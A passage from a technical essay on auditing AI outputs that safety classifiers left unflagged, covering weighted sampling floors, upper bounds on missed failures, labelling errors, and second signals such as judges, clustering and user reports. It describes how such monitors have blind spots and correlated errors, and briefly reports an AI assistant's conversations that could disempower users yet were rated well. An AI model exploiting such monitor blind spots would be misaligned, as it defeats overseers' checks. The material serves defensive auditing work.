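To get a uniform share of 0.3 in the running example, $c$ has to be about 0.00034, or 340 times the lowest score. The constant in Pinterest's simulation corresponds to a share of 0.000005, so only about one run in 20 would include any draw that doesn't depend on the scores.

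A fixed constant also gives a different share whenever the scores change. If a new classifier's scores were twice as high on average, the constant of 0.00034 would give a share of about 0.18 instead of 0.3. Choosing $\lambda$ and calculating the constant from it is safer.

Alternatively, a hard minimum raises any draw probability below a set level to that level and scales down the others to compensate. It limits the weights as well as a mixture does and uses no extra labels on high-scoring outputs. In the example this saves only about 1% of the uniform draws, because 99% of the outputs are in the low-score region. The auditor also loses the mixture's uniform draws, which form a plain random sample that can provide an estimate without using the scores.

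A minimum number of labels per stratum protects small groups better than a uniform share does. Suppose that 5,000 of the low-score outputs are in one language. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the audit would draw about three of them, whereas a minimum of 60 would be enough to detect a failure rate of 5% in that language. The same minimum does little for a very large group. Sixty labels from the whole low-score region would give each output only a 1 in 16,500 chance of selection. The two methods therefore work well together, provided that the auditor can divide the outputs into useful groups, for example by topic.

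If some failures would do much more harm than others, the auditor can scale the floor to severity. Let $v_i$ be the harm output $i$ would do if it were a failure, and let $V$ be the sum of these values. Replacing $\lambda/N$ with $\lambda v_i/V$ keeps $v_i/p_i$ at or below $V/\lambda$, by the same argument as before. Suppose that 10,000 of the million outputs come from agents that can make payments, and that a failure in one of these would do ten times as much harm as a failure in any other output. The floor for these outputs would be about nine times the uniform one, while the floor for all other outputs would fall by only 8%.

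The auditor must judge an output's severity before a reviewer has read it. Known facts, such as how many people saw the output or which tools the model could use, are a better basis for this than another classifier's prediction, which may be wrong about the same outputs as the first.

### Keeping a floor in adaptive designs

A floor is more important in adaptive designs, which update their sampling probabilities as labels come in and tend to sample less where they have found nothing. In a test of one such method, *Adaptive Importance Sampling in General Mixture Classes* (2007) reports that in most runs at least one component of the mixture either duplicated another or disappeared as its share fell to zero.

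*In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS* (2017) presents OASIS, a method for testing software that decides whether two database records describe the same thing. OASIS groups record pairs by score, estimates the rate of true matches in each group, and updates the estimates after every label. The sampling probabilities that minimize theoretical variance can be zero for some pairs, so parts of the data may never be explored and the estimate may never approach the truth. OASIS therefore gives uniform sampling over all $N$ pairs a weight of $\varepsilon$ at every step, which keeps each pair's probability of being drawn at or above $\varepsilon/N$.

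The rest of the OASIS design, if applied to unflagged outputs, would sample each group in proportion to its size times the square root of its estimated failure rate. In the running example, the low-score region would start with about a quarter of these draws, but its share would shrink as its outputs were labeled harmless. A single failure among the first 600 labels from the region would raise the share to more than 90%. An adaptive design can therefore respond quickly to a blind spot once a uniform draw has found the first failure there.

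The size of the floor should not depend only on past labels. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), by Zrnic and Candès, uses a model to predict labels and samples more heavily where the model seems uncertain. It also mixes in a share of uniform sampling, in case the model has near-zero uncertainty about items it gets badly wrong. When there is historical data, the method uses the share that would have minimised the variance on that data. Otherwise the analyst chooses the share, with a default of 0.5 when labels arrive one at a time.

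Tuning the share of uniform draws on past labels would be a mistake for an audit with a blind spot. If earlier audits found failures only among the higher-scoring outputs, the calculation would set that share to zero, because uniform draws would appear only to take labels away from those outputs.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) makes the tuning more cautious. Its method allows for a set range of errors in the estimated uncertainty and picks the mixture that does best in the worst case within that range. In tests on survey data, census data and text labelled by a language model, sampling by uncertainty alone was sometimes worse than uniform sampling, while the robust method was essentially never worse than either. But the range is chosen by cross-validation on labelled data, and the results are sensitive to it. If the labelled data contains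 no blind-spot failures, the range may well be too narrow.

Li and colleagues also compare ways to move from a score-based design to a uniform one. The linear path is the defensive mixture. They recommend the geometric path by default, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities and did best on the survey data. However, the geometric path has no fixed minimum, and an output with a probability of zero stays at zero until the design is fully uniform. In the running example, moving 30% of the way along the geometric path is the same as raising the scores to the power 0.7. The low-score region would then get about 71 draws with weights of about 14,000, compared with 596 draws with weights of 1,662 on the linear path. The linear path is therefore the better choice for an auditor worried about near-zero scores.

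Some adaptive methods shrink the floor over time. In Delyon and Portier's (2019) *Safe adaptive importance sampling*, the share of draws from a broad "safe" distribution goes to zero, but slowly enough that the method keeps exploring. They prove that the estimate then becomes as precise as if the sampler had used the target distribution from the start. In one illustration, the safe share is 1 for the first 500 draws, 0.1 for the next 500 and 0.05 for the last 500.

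The proof assumes a smooth, fixed target density that the sampler can calculate, up to a constant, at any point it visits. Each draw therefore gives information about nearby points. In an audit, by contrast, finding one output harmless tells the auditor very little about the others with the same score, and new kinds of output arrive every week. An auditor might reasonably begin by drawing a large share of the sample uniformly and reduce that share as labels accumulate, but should not reduce it below a fixed minimum.

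### The objection that uniform labels are wasted

Almost every uniform label goes to a harmless output. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the auditor labels about 600 uniformly sampled outputs that will probably include no low-score failures, and the estimate of the higher-scoring failures gets less precise. Restoring that estimate's standard error to 61 would take about 2,900 labels instead of 2,000, which is expensive if experts do the labelling.

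But as the first section showed, auditing by score alone is not optimal even if the scores are right. If the low-score region contains only one failure, as expected from its scores, a uniform share of about 0.26 minimises the variance and reduces the true standard error from about 636 to about 84. In practice the auditor would rarely notice the benefit, since a typical audit without a floor would miss only one failure out of 801. With 200 failures in the region, the best share is about 0.84, well above Hesterberg's usual range. The auditor does not know which case applies, so a share of 0.3 is a reasonable compromise.

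The auditor can also use the uniform labels to estimate how often outputs in each score range are failures, which helps in designing later samples. The labels reduce the risk of estimating a failure rate of zero for a score range just because nobody has checked outputs in that range.

The objection is stronger when the budget is small. With 200 labels and $\lambda = 0.3$, about 60 labels would come from the low-score region. If all 60 outputs were harmless, the auditor could rule out only failure rates above about 5%, which corresponds to nearly 50,000 failures. To learn anything useful about rare failures, an auditor with so few labels has to pool uniform draws from many audits or use some of the labels to search directly for the kinds of output the classifier is most likely to miss.

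## Estimating the number of missed failures and its upper bound

Suppose the auditor in the running example draws 2,000 outputs with a uniform share of 0.3, and reviewers label them. In a typical audit of this design, 1,404 of the draws are outputs that scored 0.08, and 112 of those are failures. The other 596 come from the low-score region, and none is a failure. The true number of missed failures is 1,000, which the auditor does not know.

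### The estimate

Under the mixture, an output that scored 0.08 has a weight of 7.12 and one in the low-score region has a weight of 1,662, whichever part of the design drew it. The estimate is the weighted total:

$$112 \times 7.12 + 0 \times 1{,}662 \approx 798.$$

It's better not to divide this total by the sum of the weights, as the Hájek estimator does. The weights of harmless outputs would then affect the estimate too, which is why an audit that had no floor and drew no low-scoring outputs would report 8% failures. In Hesterberg's simulation with 40 draws and no floor, normalising this way made the mean squared error about 60 times as large, which is worse than the error from plain random sampling. It roughly tripled the error with a uniform share of 0.1 and increased it by about a quarter with a share of 0.5.

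A floor therefore removes most of the harm, but the plain total is still the safer default for rare failures. The plain total works poorly for common properties, because plain estimates of the failures and the harmless outputs may not add up to a million. For quantities like the average length of an output, Hesterberg recommends the regression estimate.

### An exact upper bound from score bands

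The usual standard error here is about 73, which gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 920. The 596 harmless labels from the low-score region have almost no effect on this limit. Election auditors have the same difficulty. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) explains that most errors are zero or small, but an occasional large one can make approximations that assume a particular distribution very inaccurate.

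An auditor can avoid the approximation by bounding each score band separately:

1. Group the outputs into bands with equal draw probabilities. Within a band, each draw is then equally likely to land on any output, so the number of failures among $m$ labels follows a binomial distribution.
2. Before anyone labels the sample, divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the bands.
3. In each band, find the highest failure rate $\theta$ at which the chance of seeing so few failures is still at least $\alpha$, the band's share of the error. If there are no failures, this means solving $(1-\theta)^m = \alpha$, so that $\theta = 1 - \alpha^{1/m} \approx \ln(1/\alpha)/m$. For $\alpha = 5\%$, this is about $3/m$.
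4. Multiply each rate by the number of outputs in its band and add the results. The sum can be too low only if at least one band's bound is too low, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

In the running example, the low-score region contributes most of the uncertainty, so it should get most of the permitted error:

| Band | Labels | Failures found | Share of error | Highest failure rate | Highest number of failures |
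|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.08 | 1,404 | 112 | 0.5% | 10.0% | 1,002 |
| Low-score region | 596 | 0 | 4.5% | 0.52% | 5,138 |
| Both | 2,000 | 112 | 5% | | 6,140 |

Splitting the error equally would give a total of about 7,060. The auditor must choose the split before seeing which one gives the lowest bound.

Using many bands loosens the bound on the total. If the auditor cut the low-score region into six equal bands with about 99 labels each, and divided the full 5% among them, the bounds would add up to about 46,600 failures. Treating the region as one band with the same 5% gives about 5,000. The true total could reach the larger figure only if every band were at its upper bound at once, which is very unlikely. Separate bounds for each language or topic are useful for other reasons, but the auditor should not add them up to bound the total.

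Real scores vary within a band. Let $P$ be the sum of the draw probabilities in the band and $p_{\min}$ the smallest of them. If the band contains $k$ failures, a draw that lands in the band picks a failure with probability at least $kp_{\min}/P$, so

$$k \le \theta \, \frac{P}{p_{\min}}.$$

When all the probabilities are equal, $P/p_{\min}$ is the number of outputs. The floor keeps the ratio close to that number in the low-score region. If scores there ranged from 0 to 0.0001, the bound would rise by at most 29%. Without a floor, an output with a score of zero would make the bound infinite.

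### Intervals designed for weighted data

Several methods use the weighted draws directly, without bands. Waymo uses one to estimate how often its self-driving cars cause events such as traffic congestion. It simulates drives, uses models to select candidate events by how likely they are to be real, and has people review the selection. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested intervals for the resulting estimates in *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*.

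One proposed method, the exponential bootstrap, multiplies the weight of each confirmed event by a random number from an exponential distribution with mean 1, sums the results, and repeats this 10,000 times. The spread of these totals gives the lower limit. For the upper limit, the method adds one imaginary event to represent what the sample might have missed. When all the weights are equal, the result is essentially the exact Poisson interval, a standard interval for counts.

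The upper limit depends heavily on the weight of the imaginary event, which Chen and colleagues call the "next weight". They consider the largest possible weight too conservative in many applications, even with a defensive mixture. They recommend estimating a typical weight instead, assuming that sampling probabilities follow a power of the true event rates. Their default is the square root, the optimal design described earlier. The next weight is then the greater of this estimate and the largest weight among the observed events.

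Following that recommendation would be a mistake when the classifier has a blind spot. In the running example, it gives a next weight of 8.5 and an upper limit of about 935, below the true total of 1,000. Even if the auditor knew the true failure rates, the formula would give a next weight of only about 55, because it averages over the failures that the design tends to draw, and 99.9% of those scored 0.08. Using the largest weight, 1,662, gives an upper limit of about 5,780.

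Chen and colleagues' own simulations show some of this danger. They simulated about a million candidates, of which roughly 1,000 were real events, and computed 90% intervals. When the review budget was very small, intervals from a more common bootstrap, which cannot allow for unseen events, missed the true rate in almost every run. The exponential bootstrap's coverage stayed close to 90% in most settings. But when the design favoured likely events much more strongly than the method assumed, its intervals missed the true rate in over 35% of runs at some budgets between 0.06% and 0.2% of candidates (the running example's budget is 0.2%).

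Betting-based confidence sequences offer a firmer guarantee. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each label, that all contain the true value with a stated probability. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, built one for company accounts. To test whether the total could be $T$, the auditor imagines a gambler who starts with one dollar. In a version for draws with replacement, let $Z_t = y_i/p_i$ for draw $t$. After each draw, the gambler's money is multiplied by

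$$1 + b\,(T - Z_t),$$

where $b$ is a stake chosen before the draw and small enough that the gambler can never go into debt. If the true total is $T$, the average of $Z_t$ is also $T$ and the bets are fair. The gambler then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. If the true total is well below $T$, the money tends to grow, and the auditor rules out $T$ once it reaches 20 dollars.

With the largest safe stake, the running example gives an upper bound of about 5,770. But a single low-score failure would wipe out nearly all of the gambler's money, and the auditor would then be unlikely to get a useful bound. Halving the stake leaves the gambler enough to continue after such a failure, but raises the bound to about 10,700 if none occurs. With either stake, the auditor can check the bound after every label and choose whether to continue. Doing that with the binomial bound would raise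 its error rate above 5%.

The bets are fair only if every draw has an average of $T$. Uniform and score-based draws have different averages under mixture weights, so the auditor has to choose between them at random for each draw instead of fixing 600 uniform draws in advance.

Shekhar and colleagues also explain that an AI system's scores can safely determine the sampling only if the ratio between each score and the true error has a known limit, because otherwise nobody can choose a safe stake. A failure with a score of 0.000001 would break any practical limit. Without a known limit, they sample by recorded value and use the scores only as a control variate, which helps if the scores are accurate and has little effect otherwise. In a safety audit, the floor makes it possible to choose a safe stake, because it keeps $Z_t$ from exceeding $N/\lambda$ whatever the score.

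Other general-purpose methods give much weaker bounds here. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing causal claims about the inner workings of AI models, notes that Hoeffding-style intervals depend only on the number and range of the observations, so they widen in proportion to the largest weight. A simple Hoeffding bound for the running example is about 91,800. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) describes a betting method that does not require the largest weight. Its upper bound comes from the weighted harmless observations, so it depends on how many low-score outputs the audit happens to draw. By a rough calculation, it would be about 80,000 here.

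| Method | 95% upper bound on all failures | Main condition or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Usual standard error | 920 | The sample must show how heavy a failure can be |
| Exponential bootstrap, estimated next weight | 935 | Failure rates must follow the sampling probabilities |
| Betting, largest stake | 5,770 | One low-score failure ruins the bound |
| Exponential bootstrap, largest weight | 5,780 | Simulations support it, but there is no general proof |
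| Exact bound by score band | 6,140 | Few bands, and a sample size fixed in advance |
| Betting, half the largest stake | 10,700 | Wider bound in exchange for freedom to stop early |
| Hoeffding bound | 91,800 | Ignores how rare failures are |

Better statistics cannot bring a valid bound down to 1,000. If the low-score region contained $k$ failures, the audit would miss them all with probability about $e^{-k/1{,}662}$. That probability is still 5% when $k$ is about 5,000, so any method that gives a much lower bound must rely on an extra assumption about the region. For an audit of fixed size, the exact bound by band is probably the best choice, because it is only slightly higher than the best alternatives and anyone can check it with a calculator.

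### When one low-score failure appears

In the running example, about one audit in nine draws a failure from the low-score region. When that happens, the estimate rises from about 800 to 2,460 and the exact upper bound from 6,140 to about 9,070. The failure is good evidence of a blind spot, but one failure in 596 labels is consistent with anything from about 40 to 9,200 failures in the region.

Chen and colleagues report a similar case from Waymo's data. Reviewers had confirmed 38 events of one type, all with small weights, and one event of another type with a large weight. Adding that one event raised the estimated rate from 231 to 385 (in rescaled units) and the upper end of the 90% interval from 472 to 2,060. With an older method, it also lowered the lower end from 148 to 141, although adding a type of event cannot reduce the true rate. The exponential bootstrap avoids this problem, which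 makes it useful for auditors who report harm types both separately and together.

An auditor might want to reduce the weight of such a case, as survey statisticians do with firms that turn out to be far larger than the business register suggested. A firm listed with five employees might carry a weight of 200 and turn out to employ 3,000 people. It would then add 600,000 employees to the estimate, even though the register probably does not contain 199 more firms like it. Statisticians commonly count such a firm only once or cap its weight.

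Orenstein (2018), in *Robust Importance Sampling with Adaptive Winsorization*, proves that capping the weighted terms never increases the variance. When all the terms are positive, lowering the cap never reduces the bias. The table shows the effect of capping every weight at 100 in the running example. The typical error is the root mean squared error, which combines bias and variance.

| Failures in the low-score region | True total | Average estimate with the cap | Typical error without the cap | Typical error with the cap |
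|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 812 | 581 | 205 |
| 2,000 | 2,800 | 920 | 1,824 | 1,884 |
| 20,000 | 20,800 | 2,004 | 5,747 | 18,800 |

Capping improves the estimate when the blind spot is small but makes it much worse when the blind spot is large. The auditor does not know which row applies, and the cap removes 94% of the low-score failures from the average estimate in every row.

Orenstein proposes an automatic rule that goes through a preset list and picks the lowest cap for which all higher caps give similar estimates, judged by their standard errors. But after a single low-score failure, the uncapped standard error is about 1,660, as large as the jump in the estimate. With ordinary settings, the rule would therefore treat estimates of 900 and 2,460 as similar and cap the weight.

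A low-score failure is also not comparable to the large firm, which gets a lower weight because its size is exceptional. The failure counts as one failure, like any other, and its weight is high because the design sampled so few of the 990,000 outputs with similar scores. Nothing about it suggests that it is the only such failure.

The auditor should first have the output relabelled, preferably by an expert who does not know its first label or its weight. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues have the system relabel the whole sample after an alert, in addition to the expert review described earlier. An auditor should also have some of the outputs labelled harmless relabelled, because rechecking the failures alone can only lower the estimate.

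If the label holds, the auditor next draws a new sample of outputs similar to the failure. Suppose the failure is in a language with 5,000 low-score outputs. The auditor labels 300 of these at random and finds 12 failures, which implies about 200 in that language, with a standard error of about 57. This estimate is far more useful than a single failure with a weight of 1,662, and the developer can use the 12 failures for retraining.

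The follow-up should not replace the original estimate. If auditors used the follow-up figure whenever they found a low-score failure and reported 800 otherwise, their average estimate would be only about 820, because most audits would find no such failure. It is better to report 2,460 as the planned estimate, with its upper bound, and give the follow-up result beside it. The auditor also should not claim to have found no failures in the rest of the low-score region, since that is true only because the auditor drew the group around the one failure in the sample. In later audits, auditors can set a separate minimum number of labels for the language and test the rest of the region with fresh uniform draws.

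### False failures multiplied by their weights

Labelling errors can distort the estimate as much in the opposite direction. Suppose reviewers wrongly call 0.5% of harmless outputs harmful. This creates about three false failures among the 596 low-score labels. Each has a weight of 1,662, so together they add about 5,000 failures to the estimate, five times the true total. The same error rate among outputs that scored 0.08 adds only about 46.

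Let $f$ be this false-positive rate and $r$ the share of real failures that the reviewers recognise. If the true failure rate is $\theta$, the labels give on average

$$\theta_L = r\theta + f(1-\theta).$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $f = 0.005$, a population with 1,000 failures appears to have about 5,900. Dobi and colleagues point out that for rare violations, false positives matter much more than missed failures. Missing a tenth of the failures lowers the estimate by a tenth, but the relative error from false positives is about $f/\theta$, which grows without limit as failures become rarer.

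An auditor who knows both rates can solve the equation for the true rate, a method called the Rogan-Gladen correction:

$$\theta = \frac{\theta_L - f}{r - f}.$$

Estimating $f$ precisely enough is difficult. If experts check the reviewers' labels on 2,000 outputs known to be harmless, the uncertainty in $f$ alone gives the corrected total a standard error of about 1,760 failures. Reducing that to 500 would take about 25,000 such outputs, far more labels than the audit used. The corrected estimate can also be negative.

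*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both error rates. In the paper's simulations, the interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. The paper also derives how to divide the checking between known harmless outputs and known failures. With the error rates above, the best split is about 38 harmless outputs for every failure.

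Their analysis also shows when a language model is not worth using as the labeller. They compare having a model label unlimited outputs while people check some of its labels with having people spend the same effort labelling a random sample. Suppose one output in a thousand is a failure and the model recognises 90% of failures. By their condition, using the model gives a more precise estimate only if its false-positive rate is below about 0.07%. This result is for unweighted samples, but false positives are at least as much of a problem when weights are large.

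The correction also assumes that the error rates apply to the outputs under audit. Lee and colleagues allow the share of failures to differ between the test data and the checked data, but their main analysis requires the model's error rate on each type of output to be the same in both. A test set of difficult cases can badly overstate $f$ for ordinary text. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, a majority vote of three language-model labels had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points below that of a single human reviewer on an expert-labelled test set. The reviewer's rate was therefore at least 2.7%, and the same rate in the low-score region would mean over 26,000 false failures there. Dobi and colleagues recommend estimating the error rates on a random part of the audit sample and applying the same weights.

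In an audit of this size, having an expert confirm every output labelled as a failure is usually cheaper, because there are only a little over 100 of them. Provided the expert is right, this removes the false positives, and the only remaining labelling errors are failures that the first reviewers missed. If those reviewers recognise a share $r$ of the failures in every band, the auditor can divide the upper bound by $r$. If $r$ is 90%, the bound of 6,140 becomes about 6,800. This adjustment fails if the reviewers miss the same kinds of harm as the classifier, because $r$ could then be close to zero in the classifier's blind spot.

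### A model reporting statement

A report should give the estimate and the upper bound together, and show how many labels came from the low-score region. For the typical audit above, it could read:

> We audited 1,000,000 unflagged outputs from [dates] under version [number] of the policy. We made 2,000 draws, 600 of them uniform and 1,400 in proportion to the classifier's score. The largest weight was 1,662. We estimate that the unflagged outputs include about 800 failures. All 112 failures in the sample came from the 10,000 outputs that scored 0.08, and an expert confirmed every failure we found. We found none in 596 labels from the 990,000 outputs with scores near zero, but that group could still contain up to about 5,100 failures. Our 95% upper bound for the total is about 6,100. We chose the score bands and divided the permitted error between them before labelling. For the upper bound,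 we assume that our reviewers recognised every failure they read. If they recognised nine in ten in each band, the bound would be about 6,800. We have not tested whether they miss the same kinds of harm as the classifier.

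## Looking for kinds of harm the score does not recognise

Uniform draws can reach any blind spot, but finding a small one takes many labels. In the running example, 200 failures lie among 990,000 outputs with scores near zero, and a 95% chance of finding at least one takes about 14,800 labels from that region. Suppose a second signal, such as another classifier, picks out a slice of 20,000 low-score outputs that contains all 200 failures. One in 100 outputs in the slice is a failure, so about 300 labels from it give the same chance.

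The saving depends on the signal's lift, which is the failure rate in the slice divided by the failure rate in the whole low-score region. Here the lift is about 50, where a lift of 1 would be no better than chance.

### Adding a second signal to the mixture

The slice can become a third part of the defensive mixture. Let $M$ be the number of outputs in the slice, $\beta$ the share of draws that come from it, and $z_i = 1$ if output $i$ is in the slice and $0$ otherwise. The draw probability is then

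$$p_i = \frac{\lambda}{N} + \beta\,\frac{z_i}{M} + (1-\lambda-\beta)\,q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the draw probability under sampling by score. The auditor has to define the slice before labelling the sample. The auditor must also know whether each sampled output is in the slice, because its weight depends on that whichever part of the design drew it.

Suppose that 600 of the 2,000 draws are uniform, 300 come from the slice and 1,100 are by score. The weight of an output in the slice falls from 1,662 to 64, and the weight of an output that scored 0.08 rises from 7.1 to 9.1. The result depends on how many of the 200 hidden failures the slice contains:

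| Hidden failures in the slice | Standard error of the estimated total | Chance of missing all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| No slice in the design | 581 | 89% |
| 200 | 140 | 4% |
| 100 | 424 | 20% |
| 4 (no better than chance) | 577 | 83% |

Even a useless signal raises the standard error for the 800 higher-scoring failures only from 73 to 83, and barely changes the standard error of the total. But these results depend on keeping the 600 uniform draws. If the auditor also moved those draws to the slice, any failures outside it would again have near-zero sampling probabilities.

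The slice also barely lowers the upper bound. About 583 of the other 970,000 low-score outputs are labelled, and even if all of the labelled outputs are harmless, that group could still contain about 5,000 failures.

If a signal is expensive, the auditor does not have to run it on everything. The auditor can take a random tenth of the low-score outputs, run the signal on those, and label 300 of the 2,000 or so that it picks out. Each output that the signal would pick then has a chance of $0.1 \times 300/2{,}000 = 1.5\%$, the same as if the signal had run on the whole region, so the chance of finding a failure is still 95%. (To calculate the weights, the auditor also has to run the signal on the outputs that the other parts of the design draw.)

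### Where a second signal can come from

The auditor can use a second classifier to look for these harms, either by having it define a slice or by sampling low-score outputs in proportion to its score. The most important requirement is that its errors differ from those of the first classifier, and a more accurate model may be worse at meeting it. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested language models as judges that choose the better of two responses. On 400 pairs from RewardBench, a general benchmark, three frontier models from different companies were right 92% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between a frontier model and a small open-weight model was 0.07. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the three frontier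 models' errors had a correlation of 0.60.

So if the first classifier learned from a frontier model's labels, a small open-weight model may be a better second signal than another frontier model. It will probably also flag more harmless outputs, since the small models were right only about 65% of the time, and those extra outputs lower the lift. The auditor can estimate the lift by running the candidate on known failures that the first classifier missed and on a random sample of low-score outputs. A second classifier will miss the same failures as the first if both learned from the same labels or an outdated policy, or if neither receives the earlier conversation.

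Users can base reports on facts that are unavailable to any classifier, such as what happened after the conversation ended. Auditors can usually label every reported output because there are few of them, which gives each an inclusion probability and a weight of 1. They can also use the reports to define a slice, such as the 20,000 low-score outputs most similar to the reported ones.

User reports miss harm when users want the harmful output or do not notice what is wrong with it. Dobi and colleagues point out that some users do not report content they seek out, and at Pinterest the prevalence of violations correlates only weakly with confirmed reports. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied conversations with the AI assistant Claude that could disempower users in ways they might regret. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for this received thumbs-up ratings more often than the baseline.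 A classifier trained on user ratings could easily miss the same harms that reports miss.

To group similar outputs into clusters, a program converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups texts with similar embeddings. Clustering by itself barely improves the chance of finding a failure. Suppose the low-score region splits into 495 clusters of 2,000 outputs, and all 200 hidden failures are in one of them. Spreading 600 labels evenly gives each cluster one or two, and the chance of finding a failure is about 12%, almost the same as with uniform draws.

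The gain comes from knowing which clusters to sample heavily. A reviewer can read 495 short summaries much faster than 14,800 outputs. If one summary looks worrying, labelling about 30 outputs from that cluster gives a 95% chance of finding a failure.

*Clio* (2024) describes a similar system. A language model rated a random sample of Claude conversations from 1 to 5 by how concerning they were, and Anthropic compared the average rating of each cluster of conversations with the share that the safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated at 0.71. Clusters with high ratings but few flags pointed to possible misses. For example, the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained roleplay on sensitive themes.

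This comparison assumes the model's ratings are correct, so a harm that both the rating model and the classifiers miss will not stand out. Anthropic warns that the system is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Clustering by topic is also unlikely to separate answers that are harmful only because of something the user said earlier.

Distance from the training data is another possible signal. Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2019), in *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, counted how often the training images activated each neuron just before a classifier's output layer. A test image got a low score if it mostly activated neurons that were rarely active in training. Among handwritten digits, the 356 images with unusually low scores had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 0.87% overall, a lift of about 13. Among photos of cats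 and dogs, the lift was only about 2.

The method also helped people describe what was missing. When nine groups of volunteers compared the least and most typical images of the digit 4, eight noticed that the least typical ones had a closed, triangular shape. Only 6% of the fours in the training data had this shape. An auditor needs a description like this to tell the developer what to add.

An audit can group outputs far from the training data into a slice. But distance from the training data fails as a signal after a policy change, because newly banned outputs may closely resemble training examples that were labelled harmless. It can also fail if it is measured using the classifier's own neurons and none of them responds to the new harm.

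The last candidate is disagreement between several models that judge the same output. The slice could contain every low-score output that at least one judge calls harmful. This works only if the judges do not all make the same mistake. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. (The set deliberately included questions on which people disagree, so some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible.)

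Kohli uses a standard formula to convert $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$ into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.39$, nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar judges cannot raise that number above $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found that 21 combinations of models and prompts were also equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helps more than adding a new prompt. Failures that every judge passes are outside the slice, so only the uniform draws are likely to include them.

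### Research on finding confident errors

Machine-learning researchers call confident errors "unknown unknowns", and the early work on them predates today's language models. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to find web pages that classifiers would get wrong. The classifiers screened pages for hate speech or adult content for advertisers. Workers submitted page addresses and earned up to 50 cents for each error, with more for errors the classifier was more confident about.

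The researchers needed several attempts to get the incentives right. At first, workers had to wait for a person to check each page, so they could not tell whether they were doing well. When the system began showing the classifier's verdict immediately, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged, because these were easier to find. The researchers then set up a separate task for finding harmful pages that the classifier had passed.

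For comparison, the researchers checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence scores. For hate speech, 27% of the workers' submissions exposed an error, compared with 9% of the sample. For adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. About a quarter of the errors that workers found were harmful pages that the classifier had classified as harmless with 100% confidence, while most errors in the random samples were near the classifier's threshold. The errors that workers found also had enough in common for a new model to learn them.

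A later paper, *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, describes a method that gives workers more guidance. The method first learns simple rules that approximate how the classifier makes its confident predictions, then shows workers one rule at a time and challenges them to find exceptions. In a safety audit, the rule might be that text about card games and probability is harmless, and the reviewer would look for harmful text on those topics.

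Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, automated the search. Their method groups items with similar features and similar confidence scores, and labels one item from each group. It then repeatedly chooses the group with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus for having few labels. It therefore returns to groups where it has found errors but still explores the others.

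They tested the method on movie-review sentences, subjective and objective sentences, Amazon reviews, and photos of cats and dogs. For the photos, they trained the classifier only on black dogs and on cats that were not black, so it confidently labelled white and brown dogs as cats. The method soon concentrated on these dogs. On all four datasets, it did better than random sampling and than picking the items farthest from the training data.

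The method is unlikely to work as well when failures are very rare. The budget in these tests was 20% of the confident predictions, which would be 198,000 labels in the low-score region. If an auditor had 600 labels and 50 equal groups, one of which contained all 200 hidden failures, the method would have about a 1 in 9 chance of finding the first failure, much like uniform sampling. Lakkaraju and colleagues also state that the method works only if errors cluster and the available features can describe the clusters; otherwise it is no better than a blind search.

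Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, identified a different weakness, which is that the method gets as much credit for finding the same error again as for finding a new kind. On the cat and dog photos, even the best possible version of it kept returning similar tabby cats near a cage. Their alternative gives credit for how much of the data the errors found so far "cover":

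$$U = \sum_x c_x \max_{q} \,\mathrm{sim}(x, q),$$

where $c_x$ is the classifier's confidence about item $x$, and $\mathrm{sim}(x,q)$ is the similarity between $x$ and an error $q$ that the search has already found. A near-duplicate adds almost nothing to $U$.

Searching for high coverage scored 24% to 46% better on this measure than Lakkaraju's method, and averaged 61% of the score achievable if every error were known in advance. The comparison favours the new method, since the older one was not designed to maximise coverage. Still, auditors usually want to know how many kinds of failure exist, so once they have a dozen examples of one kind, they should search elsewhere.

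More recent work searches the outputs a language model could produce as well as those it has produced. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it gave only its most predictable answer to each. When it gave 10,000 random answers per question, it produced at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

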